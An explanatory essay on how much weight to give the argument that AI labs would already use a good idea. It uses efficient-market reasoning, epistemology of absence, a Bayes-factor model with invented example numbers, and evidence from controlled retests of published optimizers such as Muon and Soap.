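# How much weight to give the argument that AI labs would already use a good idea

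## The argument and the ways it is used

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. People outside these labs often propose ways to make the models better or safer, and a common reply is that if the idea worked, the labs would already be using it. The labs employ many of the best researchers in the field, have far more computing power than almost anyone else, and compete hard with one another, so if they do not seem to use an idea, it is probably bad. This inference is the non-use argument.

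Suppose a schoolteacher suggests on an internet forum that a language model, which learns by predicting text, should be given that text in roughly the order a child would meet it. Simple and kindly stories would come first, and the rest of the internet later. Someone replies that the order of training data is an obvious thing to experiment with, that the labs have had years to do so, and that none of them advertises a model raised like a child. The reply offers no evidence about children, stories or training data. Someone who knows little about the subject could make the same argument just as well against nearly any other proposal.

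Experts reason this way too. A reader asked Sebastian Raschka, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, about Coconut, a method that lets a language model do its intermediate reasoning in its internal numbers instead of in written words. Raschka called it promising and, in hindsight, obvious, but he had not seen any notable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) adopt it. He suggested that it might work poorly in larger models, or that everyone might be too risk-averse. Another writer replied that many model providers were already moving toward this kind of reasoning, so the idea may not have been neglected at all.

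### The banknote on the pavement

Much of the non-use argument's persuasiveness comes from finance. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information and that traders quickly take any easy profit. If everyone could see that a share would be worth more next month, they would buy it today and the price would rise. An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong, but an ordinary investor can't predict, on average, which way it will move.

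The economist John Kay tells an old joke about this argument. A colleague's wife points out a $10 bill on the pavement, and he tells her not to be silly, because if there were one, someone would already have picked it up. Kay thinks the man is right, since people rarely drop banknotes, others soon pick them up, and a thing on the pavement that looks like a banknote is probably litter. Kay rates the efficient market hypothesis as 90 per cent true and allows that a few skilled searchers, such as Warren Buffett, might do well out of the other 10 per cent.

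Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground* (2014) improves the joke by moving the note to the middle of Times Square and leaving it there for a week. A note dropped a minute ago may well be real, but one that has lain in such a crowd for a week is much more likely to be painted on the ground. This suspicion depends on many people having walked past a note that was easy to see and easy to pick up. Readers of the post found cases where one of these conditions fails. One asked how long a $20 bill would lie on the floor of a clinic for back injuries. Another imagined passers-by who are all so sure the money is fake that nobody checks. In research, the first case corresponds to an idea that is expensive to test, and the second to an idea that every team skips because it assumes another team has tried it.

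The strength of the hypothesis depends on which information prices are supposed to reflect. The lecture slides of Franzoni (2026) give the three standard versions, which date from 1967. In the weak form, prices reflect only past prices; in the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information; and in the strong form, they reflect everything any participant knows, including private information. The non-use argument also varies in strength. The claim that the labs have already thought of whatever is in an outsider's notebook is much stronger than the claim that they have read and considered a famous paper.

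The same slides give a 1980 result by Grossman and Stiglitz that a market cannot be perfectly efficient if information is costly to gather. An investment firm will pay millions for a research division only if it can profit from trading on what the division finds, so some mispricing has to remain to fund the research. Similarly, a lab that pays a large staff to look for better training methods evidently expects that there are good methods still to be found. This doesn't establish whether an outsider is well placed to find them.

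People apply the efficient-market hypothesis to research because the competition looks similar. A few traders can correct a mispricing even if everyone else misses it, whereas a new academic theory becomes the accepted view only after most of the field sees its merits. Labs look more like traders in this respect, because one lab can adopt a better training method without persuading its rivals, who then have to catch up or fall behind. But a research idea has no price. A share price publicly summarizes what traders believe, and a trader who disagrees with it can make money by pushing it the other way. A researcher who thinks the labs are wrong to ignore some method has nothing to buy or sell, and no public number showing what the labs think of it.

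### Bai Li's rule for research ideas

The most explicit application of the efficient-market argument to research is Bai Li's *The Efficient Market Hypothesis in Research* (2021). Li, a computational linguist with a doctorate from the University of Toronto, compares solvable open problems to the banknotes. A researcher picks one up by solving the problem and publishing, after which nobody else can publish the same paper. Li argues that practically every gap a non-expert sees is an illusion. Experts in a specialty that only a handful of people understand do see real gaps, but these don't last long. For example, Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and it broke the records on the standard language tests. Researchers raced to apply it to every important problem they could find, and by the middle of 2019 the straightforward applications were gone.

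Li draws a working rule from this. If an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years or more, probably someone has already tried it or it does not work. A gap is more likely to be real if the tools are only a few months old, if the work requires data or resources that nobody else can get, or if it takes a rare combination of insights. The schoolteacher's proposal does badly by this rule, since anyone can think of reordering the training data and the means to do it are old. An idea that relies on an ability models acquired last month would do much better.

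In the discussion that followed, the statistician Radford Neal objected with examples of good methods that researchers had neglected for decades, and Li agreed that the rule holds more for incremental work than for truly groundbreaking ideas. Li thought that if a typical paper at the main computational linguistics conferences had not been written, someone else would almost certainly have published something very similar within a year or two. Deep learning was an exception because, although the tools existed earlier, few people before 2010 expected neural networks to work, so few looked. This is a large concession, because today's AI models run on deep learning.

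Applying Li's rule to labs raises two further difficulties, which have opposite effects. An academic can search the literature to find out whether somebody has already tried an idea, but an outsider usually can't find out whether a lab has, because labs have little reason to publish their failures and good commercial reasons to hide their successes. On the other hand, Li observed that academics leave many small adjustments untouched because the result would not be enough for a paper, whereas a lab may find a small adjustment well worth making, since one that cuts the cost of a very expensive training run by two per cent pays for itself several times over.

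### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse when they call a system efficient.

A price is efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict its average movement. A market is inexploitable if the observer cannot profit from its mistakes, even visible ones. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a housing market in which many buyers are convinced that prices only go up. Sceptics may be sure that prices will fall, but they have no practical way to bet against an individual house. With a share, they could borrow it, sell it and buy it back later for less. With a house, they can only stay away, so the enthusiasts go on setting the price. But any investor could buy a house that was obviously too cheap.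 A housing market may therefore contain many overpriced houses and very few bargains.

A system is adequate if it takes the cheap opportunities to do good that are open to it. Adequacy concerns the rate of exchange between two things, such as lives saved per dollar, whereas exploitability concerns a single thing that an individual is trying to get more of. A system can be impossible to exploit and still be badly inadequate. Yudkowsky shows how with a deliberately simple model of academic research, in which every project requires both a researcher and a funder. Researchers will take on any visible project that brings at least two citations per day of work, and funders will support anything that brings enough prestige per dollar. A project that would save many lives very cheaply, but bring few citations and no prestige, would not get done. A lone altruistic researcher couldn't find a funder,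 and a lone altruistic funder couldn't find a qualified researcher. Nobody could gain citations or prestige by fixing the problem either, because everyone is already competing as hard as they can for both.

An outsider can sometimes still find something that helps in their own situation. Yudkowsky's wife had winter depression, for which the standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. He wondered whether much more light would help, found no studies of it, and strung up more than a hundred LED bulbs in their apartment. It seemed mostly to work. This was one patient with no control group, so it is weak evidence about the treatment. But he didn't think anyone was competing very hard to run such studies, so he did not take their absence as strong evidence against the idea.

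In a much larger example from the book, Yudkowsky claims he recognized that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was a mistake that cost the country trillions of dollars. Matthew Barnett (2023) disputes this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* and thinks the error undermines a key point of the book. The three concepts don't depend on the Japan example, but the dispute is a fair warning about how easily an amateur can feel sure that the experts are wrong. Yudkowsky himself cautions that anyone who relaxes their self-skepticism even slightly can produce an inadequacy argument against just about anything.

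For AI, the argument's strength depends largely on what the idea would do. A capability idea makes models more capable or cheaper, and labs compete on both, so an unused one resembles the underpriced house. A safety idea makes models better behaved or easier to check, and customers and regulators reward only some of these improvements. Where they don't reward an improvement, the absence of a method may be better evidence of what labs compete for than of whether the method works.

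### From small experiment to final training run

What counts as "using" an idea is unclear, because a method passes through several stages before it reaches a model the public can try. It usually starts as a small experiment. A researcher trains two small models that differ only in the new method, gives both the same amount of computation, and compares how well they predict unseen text. This can take as little as a few chips and a few days.

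If the method helps, the lab tries it in bigger runs, at several sizes, to see whether the gain grows, holds steady or disappears. It can disappear because a larger model learns on its own what the method was providing. Engineers also have to check whether the method runs fast on the lab's hardware and works with the other changes colleagues want to make to the model.

The lab then fixes its recipe and commits a very large amount of computation to a single model in the final training run. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that was economical for its time, took 2.788 million hours of work by graphics processors, the chips that do the training. That is about 318 years on a single chip. An experiment that occupies one chip for a week uses about one part in 16,600 of that computation, so a good result still has to hold at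 a much larger scale, and an unexpected problem in the final run is very expensive. After this run, the lab trains the model further on examples and feedback that shape its behaviour. Labs can repeat this phase, called post-training, more often, so a method that works there need not wait for the next big run.

Even if a method works at every scale, a lab may not adopt it. Somebody has to maintain it, it may slow the model down for users, and it competes with dozens of other plausible ideas for the same engineers. Outsiders can't tell these outcomes apart. Dubach cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues, who checked the top ten models on every major benchmark and found that all were transformers, the neural network design that has dominated language models since the late 2010s. But the survey doesn't show whether a given rival design lost in a small experiment, lost in a bigger run, or was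 never tried.

### Dismissing, predicting, publishing

People use the non-use argument for three purposes, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

People most often use the argument to dismiss an idea, reasoning that it must be bad because the labs don't use it. That inference is good only if some competent lab knew of the idea, tested it fairly, and had a reason to adopt it if it worked. How much non-use should then lower confidence in the idea is a question of probabilities. Dismissing ideas this way also affects what people attempt. *The Field of AI Alignment* is an essay about why research on making AI do what people intend has gone badly. One commenter on it lists not being "efficient market pilled" among the traits that the hardest parts of that work demand, since a person has to believe that more is possible to aim for it.

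Others use the argument to predict that labs will find or adopt an idea without help. Somebody who says this usually grants that the idea is good, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing it. The attitude is common outside AI too. A reader of EconLog (2024) recalls a boss who said that if he could imagine a piece of software, someone had already made it, and who sent the reader to buy it. A commenter at Slate Star Codex thought in sixth grade of using electrovibration, in which an electric charge makes a smooth surface feel textured, to build displays that people could touch. The commenter assumed that real engineers were already working on it, but later learned that anyone could have built such a device as soon as the parts went on sale, and that some 60 years later only one other person seemed to be interested.

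The prediction depends on someone at a lab looking for good ideas soon enough to matter. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten doubts that the labs will try their hardest to find a new paradigm for AI until the current approach of making models and training runs ever larger reaches some kind of limit. If that is right, an idea from a different paradigm could go unused for years even though very capable people could easily find it.

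The third use of the argument is to justify publishing, on the grounds that the labs must already know the idea and so a paper can do no harm. This comes up mainly with capability ideas, where an author may worry about speeding up a technology that is already moving fast. Finance offers some direct evidence against this reasoning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The myth that markets get prices right won't die* (2018) describes work by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff on market anomalies, which are patterns in share prices that should not exist if the market is efficient. They found that the patterns often held up after researchers had discovered them, contrary to the suspicion among defenders of efficient markets that most were flukes in old data. The patterns faded only once finance professors had published papers about them, apparently because traders read the papers and traded on the patterns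 until the profits shrank. Although these professionals had every incentive to find the patterns first, a professor who published on the assumption that they already knew would often have been wrong.

Using the argument to justify publishing an idea also requires assuming more about the labs than using it to dismiss one. One lab's careful test may be enough to show that an idea is bad. But a paper changes nothing only if every lab that could use the idea already knows it. If only one lab knows it, the paper gives it to the rest.

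## What the absence of use can show

The non-use argument has two steps. Someone who hasn't heard of any lab using an idea concludes that no lab uses it, and then that the idea is bad. The first step follows the reasoning in the title of a chapter by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). On Goldberg's account, silence is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the source would have found out and reported it if it were true.

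Goldberg gives two everyday examples in a column for the Illinois Times. Anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume it is still standing. But a friend of Goldberg's refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had given it little coverage.

In the book *Relying on Others* (2010), Goldberg lists five conditions that together make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge. A paper on news coverage, *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, illustrates them with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rightly dismisses the claim. Some newspapers report on wars, and they reliably find out about them. Enough time has passed for a report to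 appear, which for a war might be an hour. She has seen no report, and her internet connection works, so she would have seen one.

The same paper describes Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A co-worker says that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason, and Jim dismisses this because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. In the example, the co-worker is right, and racial injustice keeps the newspaper from covering such things reliably. Jim reasons exactly as Victoria does, but his newspaper is less reliable than hers on the question at hand, and he doesn't realize it.

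AI labs meet some of Goldberg's conditions better than others. They look for better training methods, but unlike a newspaper they have no duty to report what they find. An idea from last month has had no time to reach a finished model. Some outsiders would also miss the news if it came out, as Raschka may have done with Coconut. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that news also has to spread beyond whoever first discovers it, often through several people. In a lab, the discoverer may be one engineer, whose news has to reach a team, then a public document, and then someone who reads such documents.

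The second step, which infers that an idea is bad because labs don't use it, resembles an argument in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026). A layperson who meets a clever-looking objection to some piece of science and can't assess it may still reason that if it were a good objection, the experts would have dealt with it by now. According to Levy, this reasoning is justified if the experts would have addressed an objection worth addressing, a good enough objection would have changed their minds, and the layperson would have heard about the change.

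The last requirement often fails for details. Levy imagines a video claiming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. If climate scientists had quietly come to agree with the video, no newspaper would have reported it, so the newspapers' silence is worthless as evidence. Levy concludes that silence supports the broad outlines of publicly important beliefs but not their details. Most proposals for training AI models concern such details. If a lab replaced the transformer, the news would probably get out, but a lab that changed the order of its training data, as the schoolteacher suggested, might never mention it.

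Levy also concedes that using this reasoning to dismiss bad objections to good science may feel no different from using it to dismiss good objections to bad science. Likewise, feeling sure that the labs would have found an idea is no evidence that they would have.

### Five links between a good idea and visible use

Levy's requirements carry over to labs quite easily, and splitting them more finely makes it possible to calculate how much the non-use argument should count. Call an idea good if it would really improve a lab's models at full scale. An outsider will see such an idea in use only if five things happen. A lab has to have heard of it, with probability *h*. The lab then has to test it properly (*t*), with a fair implementation and in a large enough model. It has to recognise the gain when the results come in (*r*), adopt the method in spite of the cost and trouble (*a*), and let this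 be seen (*v*). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance that a good idea is visibly in use is their product:

*q* = *h* × *t* × *r* × *a* × *v*

Bad ideas get into use as well, for instance when a lab misreads a noisy experiment or copies a rival. Call the chance of seeing a bad idea in use *f*. An outsider will then see no use with probability 1 − *f* if the idea is bad, and 1 − *q* if it is good. Dividing one by the other gives the Bayes factor against the idea, which is how many times likelier the silence is if the idea is bad than if it is good:

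Bayes factor = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 ideas are good, *q* is 0.47 and *f* is 0.02. Labs will visibly use about 93 of the good ideas and 16 of the bad ones, leaving 107 good ideas and 784 bad ones that nobody seems to use. An outsider who picks one of these 891 at random has a 12 per cent chance of picking a good idea, compared with 20 per cent when picking from all 1,000.

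The table gives this case and two others, all with a 20 per cent starting chance and the same *f*. All the inputs are invented, so the table shows how the argument's strength changes under different assumptions, but it can't show whether any real idea is good.

| Idea | *h* | *t* | *r* | *a* | *v* | *q* | Bayes factor against | Chance the idea is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy win | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 4.3 | 5.5% |
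| Middling idea | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.8 | 12% |
| Costly safety idea | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 20% |

People who make the non-use argument usually have an easy win in mind, meaning an idea that labs know about, can test cheaply and would be glad to have. Even if each of the five links between such an idea being good and being visibly in use is nearly certain, there is still a 23 per cent chance that a good idea is not visibly in use. For non-use to give a Bayes factor of 10 against the idea, each link would have to hold about 98 per cent of the time.

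Non-use is almost no evidence against the costly safety idea. A good idea of this kind has a 2.5 per cent chance of being visibly in use and a bad one 2 per cent, so an outsider should expect to see no use either way. The figure for adoption is low because the method makes models slower or more expensive without bringing in customers. The figure for testing is low because it can be hard to say what a successful test of a safety method would look like.

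The weakest link matters most, because *q* cannot exceed the smallest number in the chain. If outsiders learn of only half the methods that labs adopt, the Bayes factor cannot rise above 1.96, however good the labs are at everything else. Cutting the easy win's adoption link from 0.95 to 0.3 lowers its factor from 4.3 to 1.3 and leaves the idea with a 16 per cent chance of being good. Raising the costly safety idea's adoption link from 0.3 to 0.95 has much less effect, bringing its factor only to 1.07, because most good ideas would still be lost at the other four links.

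Anyone using the argument should therefore ask at which step a good idea of this kind would most likely have stalled. For the schoolteacher's proposal, *h* must be close to 1. It is less certain whether a lab has tried it carefully in a large model, and whether an outsider would know. Li's rule that an obvious idea becomes suspect after about three years makes sense as a claim about *h* and *t*, which rise as more people have had time to think of the idea and try it.

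The formula also implies that seeing a lab use an idea is much stronger evidence that the idea is good than seeing no use is evidence that it is bad. For the middling idea, visible use is about 23 times more likely if the idea is good than if it is bad, and would raise its chance of being good from 20 to 85 per cent. Seeing no use lowers that chance only from 20 to 12 per cent.

### More labs, but not independent ones

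So far *q* has stood for all labs together. A defender of the argument would point out that there are several labs, and that a good idea goes unused only if every one of them misses it.

Suppose there are three labs, and the middling idea's links apply to each one separately. If the labs searched independently, their three factors of 1.84 would multiply to about 6.2, and the idea would have only a 4 per cent chance of being good. The absence of use would then be a respectable argument against the idea.

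But labs do not search independently. Their researchers read the same papers, train models on similar chips and have often worked at one another's labs. Suppose that half of all good ideas suit the way labs work, and each lab has a 90 per cent chance of visibly using any one of them. The other half face an obstacle that every lab shares, such as a poor fit with the available chips, and each lab has only a 3 per cent chance of visibly using any one of those. Each lab's average chance of visibly using a good idea is the same as before. Yet if none of the three labs visibly uses an idea, the odds that it is good now fall only by a factor of about 2.1, which leaves it an 11 per cent chance. Nearly all the unused good ideas are ones with the shared obstacle, and a fourth or fifth lab with the same obstacle would hardly help to find them.

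The extra labs therefore add the most evidence when they differ from the others in ways relevant to the idea. A lab with different hardware, different customers, or a research director with unfashionable tastes adds more than another lab that resembles the first three.

### How much the base rate is doing

The 20 per cent in these examples is a base rate, the share of ideas of a given kind that turn out to work, regardless of who uses them. Much of the doubt attributed to the non-use argument comes from this low base rate.

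Suppose that only 2 in every 100 proposals on an internet forum would improve a large model. A reader who dismisses all of them because the labs would already be using any good ones will be right 98 per cent of the time. The reader would do just as well by dismissing them all without considering the labs, so this record doesn't show that the argument works. Applying the middling idea's factor of 1.8 lowers the chance that a given unused proposal is good from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent, which hardly changes what anyone should do about it.

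One way to separate the two is to imagine that somebody posted the same proposal this morning, before any lab could have used it. If the critic would doubt the new proposal nearly as much, the doubt comes from the base rate. That can be a good reason for doubt, since most ideas fail when tested, and experiments can measure how often. But it applies to ideas in general, so an author can answer it by showing that this idea is better supported than most.

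The distinction matters most when there is direct evidence. Suppose a careful experiment on the middling idea gives a result that is ten times likelier if the idea is good than if it is bad. That would raise the probability that the idea is good from 12 per cent, the estimate after accounting for the labs' non-use, to 58 per cent. Someone who keeps arguing that the labs would already be using it is letting a factor of less than 2 outweigh a factor of 10. Non-use can still matter when the evidence for an idea was already good. The same factor of 1.8 lowers an idea's chance of working from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, which might be enough to change a decision about whether to fund it.

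If an estimate of the base rate comes from ideas that labs had already passed over, it already includes the effect of non-use. Applying the Bayes factor as well would count non-use twice and make the idea look worse than it is.

### What it costs to find out

Economists have explained in some detail why even financial markets leave mistakes uncorrected, and their reasons apply at least as well to research. This weakens the comparison with financial markets as an argument that *q* is high.

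One of them is the cost of information, which keeps a market from being perfectly efficient. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz imagine a share whose return has two parts, one that traders can learn by paying a fixed cost and one that nobody can foresee. Traders who pay will buy when the share is cheap given what they have learned, and this pushes the price up. The other traders can then infer some of the information from the price without paying, but not all of it, because the price also moves when the supply of shares changes at random.

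As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it, and another trader gains less by paying. The market settles when traders do equally well whether or not they pay. If the price revealed everything, each trader who had paid could do just as well without paying, so they would all stop. But then the price would contain no information, and a trader could gain by paying again. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that the market has no stable outcome in this case. A working market must have what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which the price reveals only part of what informed traders know.

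Their equations show how large it is. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the discoverable variation that the price reflects is

1 − (*e*^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *c* is the cost of the information, *a* is how strongly traders dislike risk, and *n* is the ratio of discoverable to undiscoverable variation in the return. If *n* is 1 and *a* times *c* is 0.1, the price reflects about 78 per cent of what traders could have discovered. If the information costs twice as much, that falls to 51 per cent.

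Putting a lab's costs into this equation would not give a meaningful answer, but the reasoning still applies. Testing an idea takes researchers' time and computing power, and a sensible lab stops when it expects the next test to take more of these than the gain would justify. Some good ideas will then remain untested, especially those that take a lot of time or computing power to check. The resources a test requires therefore directly affect *t*. A trick that one person can try in an afternoon has probably been tested somewhere, while an idea that only helps in a very large model may not have been properly tested anywhere.

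Labs can also try to save money on testing by judging ideas from what their rivals use, much as uninformed traders infer information from the price. If every lab decides not to test an idea because no rival uses it, then nobody tests it, and its absence provides no information about whether it works. The non-use argument is therefore most reliable when people inside labs don't rely on it themselves.

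### Why a known mistake can survive

Someone who finds a mistake must also be able to correct it. In finance, traders usually do this through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Textbooks describe arbitrage as free of risk and requiring no money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that real trading is far from this description.

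In one example, a trader buys a contract for German government bonds in London at 240,000 marks and sells an identical contract in Frankfurt at 245,000. The two prices must eventually meet, so the trader is certain to profit by holding both contracts until they do. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000 while the London price stays the same, the trader has to hand over 5,000 marks immediately, even though the gap has doubled and the trade is more attractive than before. A trader who doesn't have the money must give up the position at a loss.

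This problem gets worse because professional traders mostly use other people's money. Their investors don't understand the strategy in detail and see only that it is losing, so they may take their money out just when the expected profit is largest. Shleifer and Vishny think something like this happened with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. As the shares fell, specialists in cheap stocks bought heavily. Prices kept falling, and many of the specialists lost most of the money they managed and had to sell, which pushed prices down further. Bank shares later did very well, but some of the specialists' funds hadn't lasted long enough to benefit.

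A team inside a lab can be in much the same position. Its members may be right that a new method will work, but they are spending someone else's computing budget, and a manager who sees a year of poor results can't easily tell a bad idea from a good one that needs more time. When Shleifer and Vishny wrote, cheap shares had only about a 60 per cent chance of beating the American market over one year, but were much more likely to beat it over five. A fund manager whose clients review the results every year might sensibly avoid those shares. A research manager with a model to release in six months has a similar reason to avoid a method that needs three years of work.

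Shleifer and Vishny say their account fits new and hard-to-understand opportunities better than well-known ones, which more and more investors learn to exploit. If research works similarly, the fact that labs don't use an idea should count more against it when it is simple and familiar than when it is strange and its advocates have trouble explaining it.

An outsider is worse placed than any of these traders, because nobody can trade against a lab's choice of research. Shorting the lab's shares would be a bet against the whole company, and everything else that moves the price would outweigh the effect of one neglected training method.

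A defender of the non-use argument can fairly reply that, although outsiders may not be able to trade, other people can do something close to it. A rival lab can adopt the neglected method and sell a better model. A researcher whose manager turns down an idea can take it to another lab, or raise money and found a start-up. These routes probably raise *q* a good deal for an idea that noticeably improves models and takes few resources to try.

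They do much less for other ideas. A start-up can show that a method works in a small model, but it may not be able to afford the run needed to test it in a large one, and its investors are in the same position as the investors in Shleifer and Vishny's funds. Researchers who change jobs carry ideas with them, which raises *h*, but they also carry opinions about what isn't worth trying, which makes the labs more alike. And if customers won't pay for a safety method, a rival gains little by offering it and a start-up would earn little by selling it.

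Outsiders with a neglected idea can also publish code and results that anyone can check. Although they won't profit from it, this is similar to a trading strategy described in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* Traders with little money spend heavily to identify overvalued companies. They can't move the price by their own trading, so they reveal their findings in a credible way and profit when the price falls.

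Good results are direct evidence for the idea. They also make it stronger evidence against the idea if labs still don't use it, because the labs are less likely to have missed it. If publication raised both *h* and *t* to 1 for the middling idea, the factor against it for remaining unused would rise from 1.8 to 2.8.

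## Controlled tests of published and untried ideas

Researchers who retest published improvements under fair conditions often find much smaller gains than the original papers reported. This is good evidence for the non-use argument, because it suggests labs lost little by ignoring most of these ideas.

Optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text, are a clear case. For years most developers of large models stayed with the standard optimizer, AdamW, even though researchers kept publishing replacements that they said trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The main training run made up more than 95 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training cost, so a real doubling of speed would have saved a great deal of money.

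### Ten rivals to AdamW

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The training runs used between one and eight times the amount of text recommended by a common rule of thumb, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

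Every optimizer has settings that somebody must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Wen and colleagues tuned these separately for each optimizer. They started from settings close to those its inventors had used, varied one at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the model's prediction error, and repeated this until no change helped. Doing this everywhere would have taken too much compute, so in later rounds they re-tuned only the settings whose best value changed with model size or the amount of text. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the settings from smaller ones. As a check, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size, and it barely improved on the extrapolated settings.

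The speedup in the table is the amount of text AdamW needed to reach a given error, divided by the amount the rival needed.

| Optimizer | Speedup first claimed | Found in models up to 520 million parameters | Found at 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
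| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |

None of the ten other optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best four, which include Muon and Soap, treat each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Their advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, models trained with Muon did no better than those trained with AdamW on standard tests of language and reasoning, and a curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

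The base rate of good ideas depends on what counts as good. Seven of the ten rival optimizers gave some real gain in small models, but none doubled training speed. Anyone using the formula for the Bayes factor should therefore start with a very low probability that a new optimizer will double training speed, and a fairly high probability that it will help a small model a little.

### How a weak baseline creates a false gain

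Many of the inflated claims came from comparing a carefully tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Several teams had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe let AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

Suppose AdamW with the old learning rate needs four billion tokens to reach some target, and a new optimizer needs two billion after its inventors spend weeks tuning it. The inventors report a twofold speedup. But if AdamW with a better learning rate also needs only two billion, the whole gain came from tuning. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally spend longer tuning their own invention than the method they hope to beat.

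Tuning the baseline isn't always enough for a fair comparison. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate when text is poorly shuffled. With properly shuffled text, Sophia's advantage disappeared for models under 500 million parameters. Stopping a test early can also give the wrong winner, because optimizers' rankings often change near the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

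Soap's inventors searched separately for AdamW's best settings, and their claim of a 1.4-times speedup over AdamW came closest to what Wen and colleagues later measured. An outsider can therefore learn something about a new method's claimed advantage by checking how thoroughly its inventors tuned the old one.

Retests found the same problem years earlier. As Wen and colleagues note, a 2021 comparison by Schmidt and colleagues found that unequal tuning could account for most of the speedups claimed for the optimizers of that time. In the same year, Narang and colleagues rebuilt many published changes to the transformer in one codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*). The changes that did help were mostly minor or had been invented in that codebase. This suggests that some of the others may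 have depended on details of the software their inventors used.

A study by Semenov and colleagues, from about the same time as the comparison of ten rivals, ranked the optimizer Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because Semenov's team processed much less text per step, which suited their smaller number of chips. The best optimizer may therefore depend on the hardware, so a lab with thousands of chips can reasonably reject one that helps a university group with eight.

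Despite the prediction that Muon's advantage would vanish at 7 billion parameters, *DGA-Muon* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) reports that further studies confirmed its advantage over AdamW in models with several billion parameters, and that the makers of the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models now use it. So a careful test on small models can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

The labs' choices look sensible overall. They passed over the weak optimizers, and Muon, which several of them adopted, was among the strongest. Soap and Kron did about as well as Muon, and better when there was a lot of training text, but they did not spread in the same way. Non-use was a fair sign that an optimizer was weak, but it didn't distinguish strong unused optimizers like Soap from weak ones like Sophia.

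### Gains that depend on scale

Muon's advantage shrank with size in these tests, but some improvements grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that training methods became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer and put older parts back into it, one at a time, to see how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. They tested:

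- the activation function, a simple formula applied inside the network;
- the method for keeping track of word order;
- normalization, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range;
- the schedule for changing the learning rate during training;
- the optimizer.

Most of these made less than a twofold difference, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost none. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the real improvement from combining them was 7.9-fold. An outsider who honestly measures a gain on a plain public model may therefore find that much of it disappears in a lab's model, which already has other improvements with some of the same effect.

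Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining progress to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. The larger was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the trend implies that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 352.

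The other change was in how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for this, and in 2022 a DeepMind team showed that the rule gave too little to text. By 2023 the correction accounted for a factor of about 3.7. On a scale where every doubling counts equally, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

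The general pattern is easier to believe than the exact factors, which depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the totals a great deal. However, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the gap between the slopes by 25 per cent. The experiments also left out training data, which may matter a lot.

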